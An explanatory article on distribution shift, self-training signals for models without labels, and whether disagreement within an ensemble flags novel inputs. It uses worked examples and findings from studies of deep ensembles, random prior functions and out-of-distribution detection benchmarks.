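# Self-trained models under distribution shift, and disagreement as a sign of novel inputs

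## What are distribution shift, self-generated training signals and disagreement?

Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced a model's training data and the process that produces the inputs it later receives. For example, a hospital replaces its scanner or a chatbot gains users in a new country, and the new inputs have no labels. Researchers have tried two ways to manage without labels. Some keep training the model on self-generated signals, which are targets or rewards that come from its own outputs. Others treat disagreement, either between several models or between repeated answers from one model, as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Both approaches depend on outputs that nobody has checked, so training on those outputs may alter the disagreement that is meant to flag unfamiliar inputs.

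### Two kinds of shift

Training data follow some joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and their correct labels Y, and a distribution shift has occurred when later data follow a different one. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs P(X) while the relation P(Y | X) between an input and its label stays the same. In research on detecting novel inputs, semantic shift commonly means the appearance of classes that the training data lacked. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates semantic shift with a classifier that learned to separate cats from dogs and then receives a picture of an airplane. None of the classifier's possible outputs is correct for the airplane. A cartoon cat would be a covariate shift for the same classifier, because it would look different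 from the training images but "cat" would still be the correct output. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two kinds of shift as independent axes, so a single input can show both, as a cartoon airplane would.

Language models encounter both kinds of shift. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, sorted real prompts by month, user group and location. They treated the differences as covariate shift, meaning that the mix of requests and their wording change while a good answer to any given request stays roughly the same. New classes appear in assistants that sort each message into a fixed list of purposes, or intents. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, worked on an assistant with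 42 intents. A request that fits no intent on the list, such as a question about income tax sent to a mattress retailer's bot, is "out-of-scope". An open-ended chatbot has no such list, which makes the two kinds of shift much harder to tell apart.

The vocabulary is not settled. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses "semantic shift" to mean a changed relation between inputs and labels rather than new classes. Researchers also disagree about what counts as novel. Under the broad definition, a novel or out-of-distribution input is any input from a distribution other than the training distribution, which can include a blurry photograph of a dog. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count the blurry dog as in-distribution because its class is known. They reserve "out-of-distribution" for unseen classes, which they divide into near and far.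 For a classifier of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, photographs of other objects are near, and handwritten digits or patches of texture are far.

### Novel, wrong, or worse on average?

Papers in this area often conflate three questions: whether an input is novel, whether the model's answer to it is wrong, and whether accuracy has fallen across a batch of inputs.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference between novelty and error in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* with a classifier that separates apes from bears. If it sees a kind of ape absent from its training set and outputs "ape", the input is novel but the answer is right. It may also mislabel an ordinary bear, which is a familiar input. A meerkat or a house number is novel, and neither possible answer is right. Jaeger and colleagues use an "outlier label" to record whether an input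 is novel and a "failure label" to record whether the answer is wrong. Only the failure label depends on the classifier, because retraining can remove some errors and introduce others but doesn't change what an image shows. Li and colleagues make a related distinction between uncertainty over which known label applies and uncertainty over whether the input came from the training distribution. A blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog raises the first kind of uncertainty whether or not blur was common in training.

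Accuracy is measured over a batch of inputs and can't be determined from any single one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful when a model's loss rises too far above the "source risk", its expected loss under the conditions in which it is known to work. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), a study of models for tables of data, contrasts harmful shifts with benign ones, in which the inputs change but performance need not suffer. Suppose a cat-dog classifier is 95% accurate and its users switch to a new camera. Every photograph may now be novel while accuracy stays at 95%. If the users instead keep the same camera but send more pictures of the few breeds the classifier often gets wrong, accuracy might drop to 85% even though no single picture looks out of place. A perfect detector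 of novel inputs would raise an alarm for the harmless change of camera and could well miss the harmful change of breeds.

### Five self-generated signals on one example

Suppose a language model is given the question "What is 17 × 6?" and assigns probability 0.6 to the answer 112, 0.3 to 102 and 0.1 to 92. The gold label, the correct answer supplied from outside the model, is 102, but the calculations that follow don't use it.

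The oldest signal is the pseudo-label, a model's own prediction that the training procedure uses as if it were the correct label. Here the pseudo-label is 112. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual loop, which is to train a classifier on labelled data, let it label the unlabelled examples on which it is most confident, add those to the training set, retrain and repeat. Examples are added only if the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the question enters the training set with 112 as its answer, but with a threshold of 0.9 it is left for a later round. The selection matters because a classifier that labelled everything at once and retrained on the result would perform just as it did before.

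Entropy minimisation needs no explicit label. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. The distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has an entropy of 1.30 bits, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower it, for example to the 0.88 bits of (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trace both entropy minimisation and confident pseudo-labels to the classification principle that the boundary between classes should run through regions with few data points.

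Other signals are rewards for reinforcement learning, in which the model samples outputs and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority-vote reward. Ten samples on the example might split into six answers of 112, three of 102 and one of 92. The most frequent answer becomes the provisional label, so the six samples that match it get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0. In their main experiments, Zuo and colleagues drew 64 responses per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. They trained on the same benchmark questions they then used to evaluate the model. This is test-time training, or further training on the unlabelled inputs on which the model will be judged. Repeated updates of this sort tend to concentrate probability on the answers that were already most likely, which is called sharpening.

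A confidence reward scores each output by the probability the model gave it. In the simplest version, if the model outputs 112 with probability 0.6, 102 with probability 0.3 and 92 with probability 0.1, those probabilities are the rewards. Real outputs contain many tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, so researchers multiply the token probabilities or average their logarithms. A variant called self-certainty measures how far the model's distribution for each next token is from uniform, then averages this over the output. He and colleagues point out that voting, unlike a confidence reward, needs final answers that a program can extract and compare, so it suits mathematics problems but not many general tasks.

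The last signal chooses labels for many examples together, so that they fit one another. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a set of labels D as

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is mutual predictability, the sum of the log probabilities the model gives each label when shown all the other labelled examples. I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. For example, the arithmetic question can be turned into two claims for the model to mark true or false, "17 × 6 = 112" and "17 × 6 = 102". Suppose that when the model is shown either claim marked true, it gives the other a 0.6 probability of being true. Marking both true then has a predictability of ln 0.6 + ln 0.6 = −1.02. Suppose also that the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4 when only 112 is marked true, for a total of −1.14, and 0.4 and 0.5 when only 102 is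 marked true, for −1.61. Predictability alone would favour marking both claims true. But the claims contradict each other, so with α = 1 that option loses one point and falls to −2.02, and the winning set calls 112 true and 102 false. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls the general idea coherence, defined as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, and argues that repeated retraining on pseudo-labels optimises the same quantity, exactly or approximately.

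All five signals favour 112, which is wrong. Had the model put 0.6 on 102, the same arithmetic would have favoured the right answer.

### How to measure disagreement

Sample disagreement is a difference between repeated outputs of one model on the same input. Language models show it because they pick each token partly at random. Cross-model disagreement is a difference between the outputs of separate models on the same input. An ensemble is a group of models, called members, that receive the same input so that a user can combine or compare their outputs. The user hopes that members that learned to agree on familiar inputs will disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the training data constrained their outputs less.

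The simplest measure is the disagreement rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained one architecture twice on the same data and measured how often the two networks gave different labels to unlabelled test inputs. If the labels differ on 80 images out of 1,000, the rate is 8%. For larger ensembles, *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) averages the rate over every pair of members.

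Counting labels throws away the probabilities behind them. A finer measure starts from the averaged prediction of the ensemble and splits its entropy in two:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, put the identity in plain words: total doubt is the average doubt inside each member plus the doubt that arises because members differ. The second part also goes by the name of Jensen–Shannon divergence. As Hülskamp and colleagues note, when all members have equal weight it equals the mutual information between the prediction and the identity of the member, or in other words how much one would learn about the answer by finding out which member gave it. Four pairs of two-class predictions show how the parts behave, with all entropies in bits:

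| Member 1 | Member 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | no |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | yes, if ties break alike |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 | yes |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | no |

The members in the top row are each fairly sure and contradict each other, while those in the next row are both completely unsure and have nothing to disagree about. Both pairs average to (0.5, 0.5), so anyone who saw only the average could not tell them apart. The bottom two rows show why the disagreement rate is a rough instrument: it misses a real difference in confidence when the top label stays the same, and registers a full disagreement when two nearly identical predictions fall on either side of one half. (Many papers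 use natural logarithms, in which case the 0.53 bits become 0.37 nats.)

Free text needs a different measure of disagreement, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarity score between pairs of answers. Sample disagreement is 1 minus the average similarity among one model's own answers. Cross-model disagreement is 1 minus the average similarity between that model's answers and those of other models, with the sample disagreement then subtracted so that variation among the model's own answers is not counted twice.

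If similarity is 1 for identical numbers and 0 otherwise, the ten samples from the multiplication example have a sample disagreement of 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. If a second model answers 102 every time, three tenths of the cross-model pairs match, and the cross-model term is 0.70 − 0.54 = 0.16. If the first model instead answers 112 every time, its sample disagreement drops to 0 and the cross-model term rises to 1, so only the comparison with another model reveals the conflict. If the second model also answers 112 every time, both measures are 0. This is false agreement, in which two or more models give the same wrong answer, and no measure of disagreement can detect it. Because the cross-model term subtracts sample disagreement, it can be negative, unlike mutual information. For example, if the first model gives the original ten samples and the second always gives the most common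 answer among them, the term is 0.40 − 0.54 = −0.14.

### How to grade a warning score

A disagreement score ranks inputs, and the usual measure of the ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a random positive case, here a novel input, scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three novel images score 0.53, 0.30 and 0.15, and four familiar ones score 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.02. The novel image scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs of a novel and a familiar image, so the AUROC is 0.75.

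A working detector also needs a threshold above which it flags an input. The false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of negative cases the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is set to flag 95% of the positive cases, so lower is better. With only three novel images, the detector must catch all of them to reach 95%, which puts the threshold at 0.15. Two of the four familiar images score above that, so the false-positive rate is 50%.

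Interpreting either number requires knowing what counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues count novel inputs as positive, whereas Hamidieh and colleagues count wrong answers. A high score on a familiar image that the classifier got wrong is a mistake under the first convention but a success under the second, so the same scores can yield quite different AUROCs. Neither measure reflects how rare positives are. Among 10,000 inputs of which 100 are novel, a detector with a false-positive rate of 20% at 95% recall correctly flags 95 novel inputs and wrongly flags 1,980 familiar ones.

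## Why would models disagree more on unfamiliar inputs?

Nobody trains the members of an ensemble to disagree. If they disagree more on novel inputs, that has to be a by-product of how they learned, and the usual explanation rests on four premises:

1. Many different functions fit the training data.
2. Separate training runs find different ones.
3. Those functions give different outputs where there are no training data.
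4. They give the same outputs where there are training data.

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) points out that researchers often take the conclusion for granted. Each premise holds for only some models.

### From query by committee to deep ensembles

The idea is older than deep learning and began as a way to choose training examples. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) credits it to Seung and colleagues, whose 1992 "query by committee" method selects which unlabelled examples to have labelled. *Structural query-by-committee* (2018) describes the procedure. The learner starts with a prior probability distribution over classifiers and keeps only those that fit every label so far, called the version space. It draws an unlabelled input at random, draws two classifiers from the version space, and requests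 the label if their answers differ. The learner then discards the classifiers that got the label wrong.

Suppose the classifiers sort parcels into light and heavy by a weight limit, and the training data includes a 3 kg parcel labeled light and a 7 kg parcel labeled heavy. Any limit between 3 and 7 kg fits. If all of these limits are equally likely, two random classifiers disagree about a 5 kg parcel half the time and about a 3.5 kg parcel 22% of the time. They never disagree about a 50 kg parcel, even though it is far heavier than anything in the training data, because every classifier that fits the data labels it heavy. The classifiers disagree only about parcels whose labels would narrow down the limit, so disagreement can miss a parcel that is very unlike the training data.

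*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) applied the committee approach to modern neural networks. The method trains several networks of the same design (five by default) on the whole training set and averages their predicted probabilities. The members differ only in their random starting weights and the random order in which they see the data. Training each member on a random resample of the data made results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Resampling makes more sense for models whose training always ends at the same solution, since without it every member would be identical. The paper's disagreement score adds up how far each member's prediction is from the average, and equals the mutual information multiplied by the number of members.

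In the Bayesian reading, the ensemble members are treated as samples from a posterior, a distribution over functions that reflects how plausible each one is given the data. Mutual information then measures epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which function is right. The average entropy of the members' predictions measures aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if we knew the right function. This reading is only approximate for ordinary ensembles. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their method non-Bayesian, and *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that even an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks does not in general match a Bayesian posterior.

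### Do separate runs find different functions?

Many functions can fit the same training data. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which several cues predict the label equally well. In a simplified version, every red training image shows a triangle (class 1), every green one a square (class 2) and every blue one an ellipse (class 3). Only three of the nine combinations of colour and shape appear, so a rule that labels the training data perfectly could label the other six in any of 3⁶ = 729 ways. One of these 729 rules uses only colour, and another uses only shape.

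Suppose the ensemble then receives a blue triangle. A member that learned colour outputs class 3, and one that learned shape outputs class 1. If three of the five members learned colour, two learned shape and all are certain, then 60% of the pairs disagree and the mutual information is 0.97 bits. Here the disagreement marks the triangle as unfamiliar, as intended. But if all five learned colour, both measures are 0, and the ensemble is as unanimous about the blue triangle as about a blue ellipse. If the user wanted to sort by shape, this is also false agreement.

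Separately trained networks tended to agree even when the cues conflicted, at least on the images that Scimeca and colleagues used. They trained three architectures from ten random starting points each, on images whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label. They then tested the networks on images covering both conflicting and agreeing cues. The networks' answers matched the colour nearly 100% of the time. For two of the architectures, the answers matched each of the other cues about a third of the time, the rate a pure colour rule would produce with three classes. The third, a convolutional network, picked up some of the other cues too. Scimeca and colleagues think the networks preferred colour because weight settings that use a simple cue, such as colour, fill a much larger volume of the space of possible weights, so random starting points usually lead to one of them.

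The same thing can happen with a cue that people would find no simpler than the alternative. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above every photograph of a truck, so either half of the image was enough to find the label. When they shuffled the digits among the images, the trained networks' accuracy fell to chance, but shuffling the vehicles made no difference. Such a network would confidently label a truck below a 0 as a car, and Shah and colleagues found that ensembles did not solve the problem. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) gives a related theoretical result. Under the paper's assumptions, if a straight boundary on a single feature separates the classes, training produces a one-hidden-layer network that relies almost entirely on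 that feature, no matter how many other features could separate them with a curved boundary.

By contrast, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, found that image models differing only in their random seed varied greatly in how strongly they preferred shape to colour when matching objects, although they classified images about equally well. These models had learned from ordinary photographs, where no single cue is likely to settle every label, which may have given separate runs more room to diverge. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Scimeca and colleagues used photographs of faces, no cue dominated completely, yet the runs mostly ranked the cues in the same order. Changing the random seed evidently produces some variety, but not necessarily in the cue that matters for a particular novel input.

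One could train the members to rely on different features instead of leaving their differences to chance. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* proposes training them one after another and removing from the data the directions that earlier members used. In the coloured-shapes example, the second member would be unable to use colour. The resulting ensembles were more accurate under simple shifts such as added noise, but it would take a separate test to show whether their disagreement is also a better warning of unfamiliar inputs.

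### Random priors as a source of disagreement

Even members that have learned different functions may extrapolate in the same way. The parcel classifiers did this at 50 kg. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues observed it in an ensemble trained on handwritten digits. Of the unfamiliar letters, its members agreed most on "I", because it looks like a 1.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes a more extreme case, in which an agent learns from rewards and uses disagreement among the models in its ensemble to decide where to explore. If the agent has only ever received a reward of zero, all the models may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places it has never visited, so it can't use disagreement to find those places.

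Their remedy gives each member a second network, called a prior function, whose random weights stay fixed during training. The member's prediction is the sum of the outputs of its trainable network and its prior function. Suppose the correct output at a familiar input is 0, and the prior functions of two members output 0.7 and −0.4. Training teaches the trainable networks to output −0.7 and 0.4, so both sums are 0 and the members agree. At an input far from the data, the prior functions might output −0.9 and 0.5. Training has not taught the trainable networks to cancel these values, and if they happen to output −0.2 and 0.1, the sums are −1.1 and 0.6. The members now disagree because the designer gave them different prior functions.

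Osband and colleagues prove that for linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure (with noise added to the training labels) draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, but they have no such proof for deep networks. A trainable network that learned to cancel its prior function on familiar inputs might also cancel it on unfamiliar ones, and the disagreement would disappear again.

A related method uses no labels. It trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on the training inputs, then uses the copying error on a new input as the warning score. Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues (2020) prove in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* that uncertainty estimates from random priors never fall below those of a hypothetical Bayesian learner. This result is reassuring only if the Bayesian learner would be uncertain about novel inputs.

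Zanger and colleagues show that, in the limit of infinitely wide networks, half the squared error of a copying network with K outputs has the same distribution as the variance among K + 1 members of an ordinary ensemble. Neither the copying network's training nor the formula for the variance uses labels, so in this limit disagreement depends on where the training inputs lie and how the architecture relates one input to another, whatever the task. This is good support for the claim that functions diverge away from the data. But these infinitely wide networks don't learn features, meaning that training doesn't change which properties of an input they represent. Real networks do learn features, and Zanger and colleagues leave open how far the equivalence holds for them.

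### Disagreement on familiar inputs

The remaining premise is that members agree where there are training data. Suppose a cat-dog classifier's training set contains many photographs of both animals together, about half labelled "cat" and half "dog". A new photograph of this kind is familiar, and ideally every member would assign each label a probability of one half, so the mutual information would be 0. D'Angelo and Henning use this case to argue for measuring disagreement rather than total uncertainty.

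Members that learned from a finite number of conflicting labels won't all predict a probability of exactly one half. If five of them give "cat" probabilities of 0.80, 0.65, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, two choose "cat" and three choose "dog". The disagreement rate is 60%, the same as for the blue triangle when the ensemble was split between colour and shape. Mutual information handles this better, giving 0.12 bits for the photograph and 0.97 for the triangle. But 0.12 is still higher than the triangle's score of 0 when all five members had learned colour. In that case, a detector using either measure would rank the familiar photograph as more novel than the unfamiliar shape.

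Such inputs are common. Li and colleagues note that many images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, contain objects from more than one class.

### Unlimited data and the choice of prior

Better training might reduce all these failures, but two theoretical objections apply even to a perfect Bayesian learner. One is from Li and colleagues. As familiar data become unlimited, the posterior narrows until the learner is sure of its parameters, and epistemic uncertainty vanishes. The cat-dog classifier would then have no doubt about which function is right, but airplanes would still be novel. Li and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty measures something other than novelty. In a small demonstration, they also found that detection of novel inputs got worse as the training set grew.

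The objection does not always hold, because the posterior narrows to a single function only if familiar data can tell all the candidates apart. Familiar data can do this for the parcel classifiers, since enough labels near the true limit rule out all but one. In the coloured-shapes example, a million more red triangles and blue ellipses would give no information about blue triangles, and a learner that gave all 729 rules equal weight would stay undecided forever. Whether unlimited familiar data removes the disagreement on novel inputs therefore depends on which functions the learner considered plausible at the start.

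That dependence is the subject of D'Angelo and Henning's objection. In their simplest thought experiment, a learner considers only two functions, which differ everywhere. A little data rules one of them out, and the uncertainty disappears for familiar and novel inputs alike. For richer models they turn to Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions and which correspond exactly to certain infinitely wide networks. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs go together, and the uncertainty at a new input x\* is

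σ²(x\*) = k(x\*, x\*) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x\*) k(x\*, xᵢ).

The first term is the uncertainty before any data. The sum is the part that the training inputs xᵢ remove, with weights βᵢ that depend on the data and on x\*. One exact observation at x = 1 is enough to show how much the kernel matters:

| Assumption built into the prior | Uncertainty at x = 1.5 | Uncertainty at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby inputs have similar outputs (length scale 1) | 0.22 | 1.00 |
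| The function repeats every 1 unit (length scale 1) | 0.98 | 0 |
| The function is a straight line through zero | 0 | 0 |

Only the top row behaves as a novelty detector should. It uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which depends only on the distance between inputs, and D'Angelo and Henning describe the resulting uncertainty as roughly a constant minus the density of the training data. The periodic prior produces a confident prediction at x = 4, well away from the observation, and that prediction is correct if the function really does repeat. Knowledge that lets a model generalise to distant inputs also lowers its uncertainty about them. On periodic data, D'Angelo and Henning found that the periodic prior had about half the test error of the RBF prior (0.014 against 0.029, with wide margins around both figures).

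Common neural networks don't have an RBF kernel. For infinitely wide networks with ReLU units, a standard building block, D'Angelo and Henning found that the uncertainty before seeing any data varies from input to input and that the kernel doesn't act as a measure of distance. In one test on pairs of handwritten digits, they compared the familiar digit such a network was most uncertain about with the picture of clothing it was least uncertain about, and the digit had the higher uncertainty. The scores therefore overlap, but this comparison doesn't measure how often. Finite networks behaved much like the infinite ones on their low-dimensional problems. Networks with cosine units came close to the RBF pattern, so a designer can choose an architecture to get closer to that behavior, although the link between uncertainty and data density probably weakens badly for high-dimensional inputs such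 as images.

### What disagreement measures

Disagreement measures how far the training procedure leaves the answer undetermined. The procedure includes the data, the architecture, the way training searches for a solution, and whatever randomness separates the models. Novelty matters because data help determine the answer, and a novel input has fewer relevant data. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) similarly separates uncertainty about a model's parameters from uncertainty caused by a change in the inputs, and notes that Bayesian methods capture the second only through the first.

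On this account, the amount of disagreement on an input depends on which models are in the ensemble. The blue triangle scores 0 in an ensemble of colour learners and close to 1 bit in a mixed one, though the image and the training data are the same. An ensemble can detect novel inputs when the inputs it is likely to receive differ from the training data in ways that at least one member has not learned to ignore.

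## Do ensembles of classifiers disagree more on novel inputs?

On average, ensembles of image classifiers disagree more about novel images than about familiar ones. But each member also tends to be less confident in its own prediction on novel images, and this accounts for nearly all of the extra disagreement. Disagreement therefore often detects novel inputs less well than simpler scores, some of which need only one network. Researchers have responded by training the members to differ, which can help a good deal if they already have unlabelled examples of the kind of novelty they want to detect.

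### Early results

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles and tested them on classes missing from the training data. They trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters, trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects, and trained on ImageNet's dogs and tested on its other categories. On the missing classes, the ensemble's averaged prediction became more uncertain as they added members. They compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which gets varied predictions from a single network by randomly switching off some of its units, and found that dropout still gave very confident predictions for some of the letters.

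In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) then compared ensembles of ten networks with several other methods on photographs, newsgroup posts and ad-click records. They distorted the photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the distortion grew, but ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. For the newsgroup posts, the networks learned ten topics and were then tested on posts about ten others. Only the ensemble's predictions were consistently more uncertain on the new topics.

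Neither paper tested whether disagreement explains these results, although many researchers credited it. Both relied mainly on the entropy of the averaged prediction, which rises when the members disagree more or when each member's prediction becomes less certain.

### Disagreement among equally unsure members

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated the two effects. They trained ordinary deep ensembles with five copies of each architecture, using ten architectures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and three on ImageNet. The shifted test images all belonged to the training classes. Some were new photographs that other researchers had collected following the original procedure, some were ImageNet pictures of CIFAR-10's classes, and others were artificially distorted.

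Their main measure of disagreement was the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the classes. It fits into a sum like the one for entropy:

U(averaged prediction) = variance + average U of the members, where U(p) = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

U is the chance that two labels drawn at random from p differ. If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average prediction has a U of 0.50, of which 0.32 comes from disagreement between the members and 0.18 is the average U of their individual predictions. If both predict (0.5, 0.5), the total is still 0.50, but disagreement contributes 0 and the average individual U is 0.50.

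The raw variance was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones, but when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members were equally unsure, the variance was almost the same. If being far from the training data made members disagree beyond making them unsure, shifted images would have had a higher variance at every level of member uncertainty. In their main examples, the gap between shifted and familiar images at equal uncertainty was around 1%, and in many other cases a permutation test could not distinguish it from chance. A few artificial distortions, such as strong noise with one of the architectures, produced larger gaps, but not consistently across models.

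An invented example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose the variance is 0.01 on images where the members are confident and 0.10 on images where they are unsure, whether or not the image is shifted. If the members are unsure about 10% of familiar images and 40% of shifted ones, the average variance is 0.019 on familiar images and more than twice that, 0.046, on shifted ones. But if we already know how unsure the members are about an image, their disagreement tells us nothing more about whether it is shifted.

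A control experiment suggests that the analysis is sensitive enough to find an effect. Abe and colleagues applied the same comparison to a Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel, a prior under which uncertainty grows with distance from the data. They fitted it to 25 points between 0 and 5 and tested it between −5 and 0. Its variance was much higher outside the training range, even at equal levels of noise. Ordinary ensembles of neural networks mostly don't show this pattern.

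What, then, does the variance measure? Part of the answer is exact. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, so lower is better, and

Brier score of the ensemble = average Brier score of the members − variance.

In the example above, if the first class is correct, the members score 0.02 and 1.62, for an average of 0.82. The averaged prediction scores 0.50, and the difference of 0.32 is the variance, so variance is the improvement from averaging. Abe and colleagues compared this improvement, image by image, with the improvement from replacing one small network with one larger network that performed as well as the ensemble. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on newly collected ones. An ensemble therefore disagrees largely on images where a small network has room to improve, whether or not those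 images are familiar.

Abe and colleagues also found that ensembles are no more accurate on shifted data than their accuracy on familiar data predicts, even when the members have different architectures. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network and saw no gain under medium or strong distortion. This is compatible with the first result if the doubled network was still less accurate than the ensemble on familiar images. Abe and colleagues claim only that a suitably chosen single network can match an ensemble, and they accept that finding one may be hard.

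### Disagreement compared with simpler scores

Abe and colleagues did not test new classes, which most novelty detectors are meant to catch. Xia and Bouganis (2022) did, in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and gave them nine sets of images from outside those classes, including similar objects, plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection, textures, medical images and random noise. They compared mutual information, which measures disagreement, with scores that do not, including energy. Energy is −ln Σ exp(vₖ), where vₖ is the network's raw output for class k before conversion to a probability, so it is high when no class gets strong support.

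| Score | Networks | Mean AUROC | Mean false-positive rate at 95% recall | Same rate, iNaturalist only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 0.86 | 62% | 59% |
| Energy | 1 | 0.89 | 48% | 46% |
| Mutual information | 5 | 0.83 | 79% | 90% |
| Average entropy of the members | 5 | 0.88 | 57% | 52% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 5 | 0.88 | 58% | 57% |
| Average energy of the members | 5 | 0.90 | 43% | 40% |

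Mutual information did far better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.83. But the entropy of a single network did better with a fifth of the compute, and the energy score did better still.

Xia and Bouganis trace the poor result to a limit on how much unsure members can disagree. Mutual information is high only when members are confident and contradict each other. On many of the novel images, each member spread its probability over several classes, so the members could not contradict each other much. Disagreement tends to be a worse warning when individual uncertainty is a better one. When Xia and Bouganis compared images with the same average entropy, mutual information was similar for familiar and novel ones, although slightly higher for textures. This extends Abe and colleagues' finding to new classes.

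The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of novel images that its creators chose because a trained network was confident about them. Mutual information was the best score there. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members were confidently wrong in different ways. A detector based on a single network's uncertainty misses such images, so users have more reason to measure disagreement if they expect confident errors than if they expect ordinary unfamiliar photographs.

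Ensembles still beat single networks in the table when both use the same score. Xia and Bouganis explain that each member is itself a novelty detector and the members make different detection errors, so averaging their scores cancels some of the errors. Averaging improves classification for the same reason. Their explanation does not use disagreement as a sign of novel inputs.

### Familiar images that look novel, and the reverse

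Because disagreement follows the members' uncertainty so closely, evidence about uncertainty scores also matters for ensembles. Li and colleagues tested these scores on single classifiers trained on ImageNet. They used human annotations to find familiar images with more than one valid label. The networks were much more uncertain about these multi-label images than about other familiar images. Using the scores to separate the multi-label images from a set of photographs of new classes gave an AUROC of only about 0.6.

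An ensemble would probably have the same problem, since its members can disagree about such images just as they can about a photograph of both a cat and a dog.

The opposite error occurred with photographs of striped textures, which belong to none of ImageNet's classes. The networks were as confident about the stripes as about familiar images, and every uncertainty score distinguished the two about as well as chance. An ensemble might do better because its members could be confident in different classes, as seems to happen with ImageNet-O. But if every member had learned to associate stripes with zebras, they would all predict "zebra", and the ensemble would not flag the images as novel either.

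Li and colleagues found similar failures across 14 networks. When they set each score's threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed as familiar, the uncertainty scores missed over 60% of novel images on average. (Some other papers use the same name for the rate at which familiar images are wrongly flagged.) The scores did even worse with a language classifier trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. The classifier was 96% accurate on familiar pairs, but the uncertainty scores missed more than 90% of the examples from two other collections. One of those collections uses the same three labels as the training data, so missing the shift there need not be harmful.

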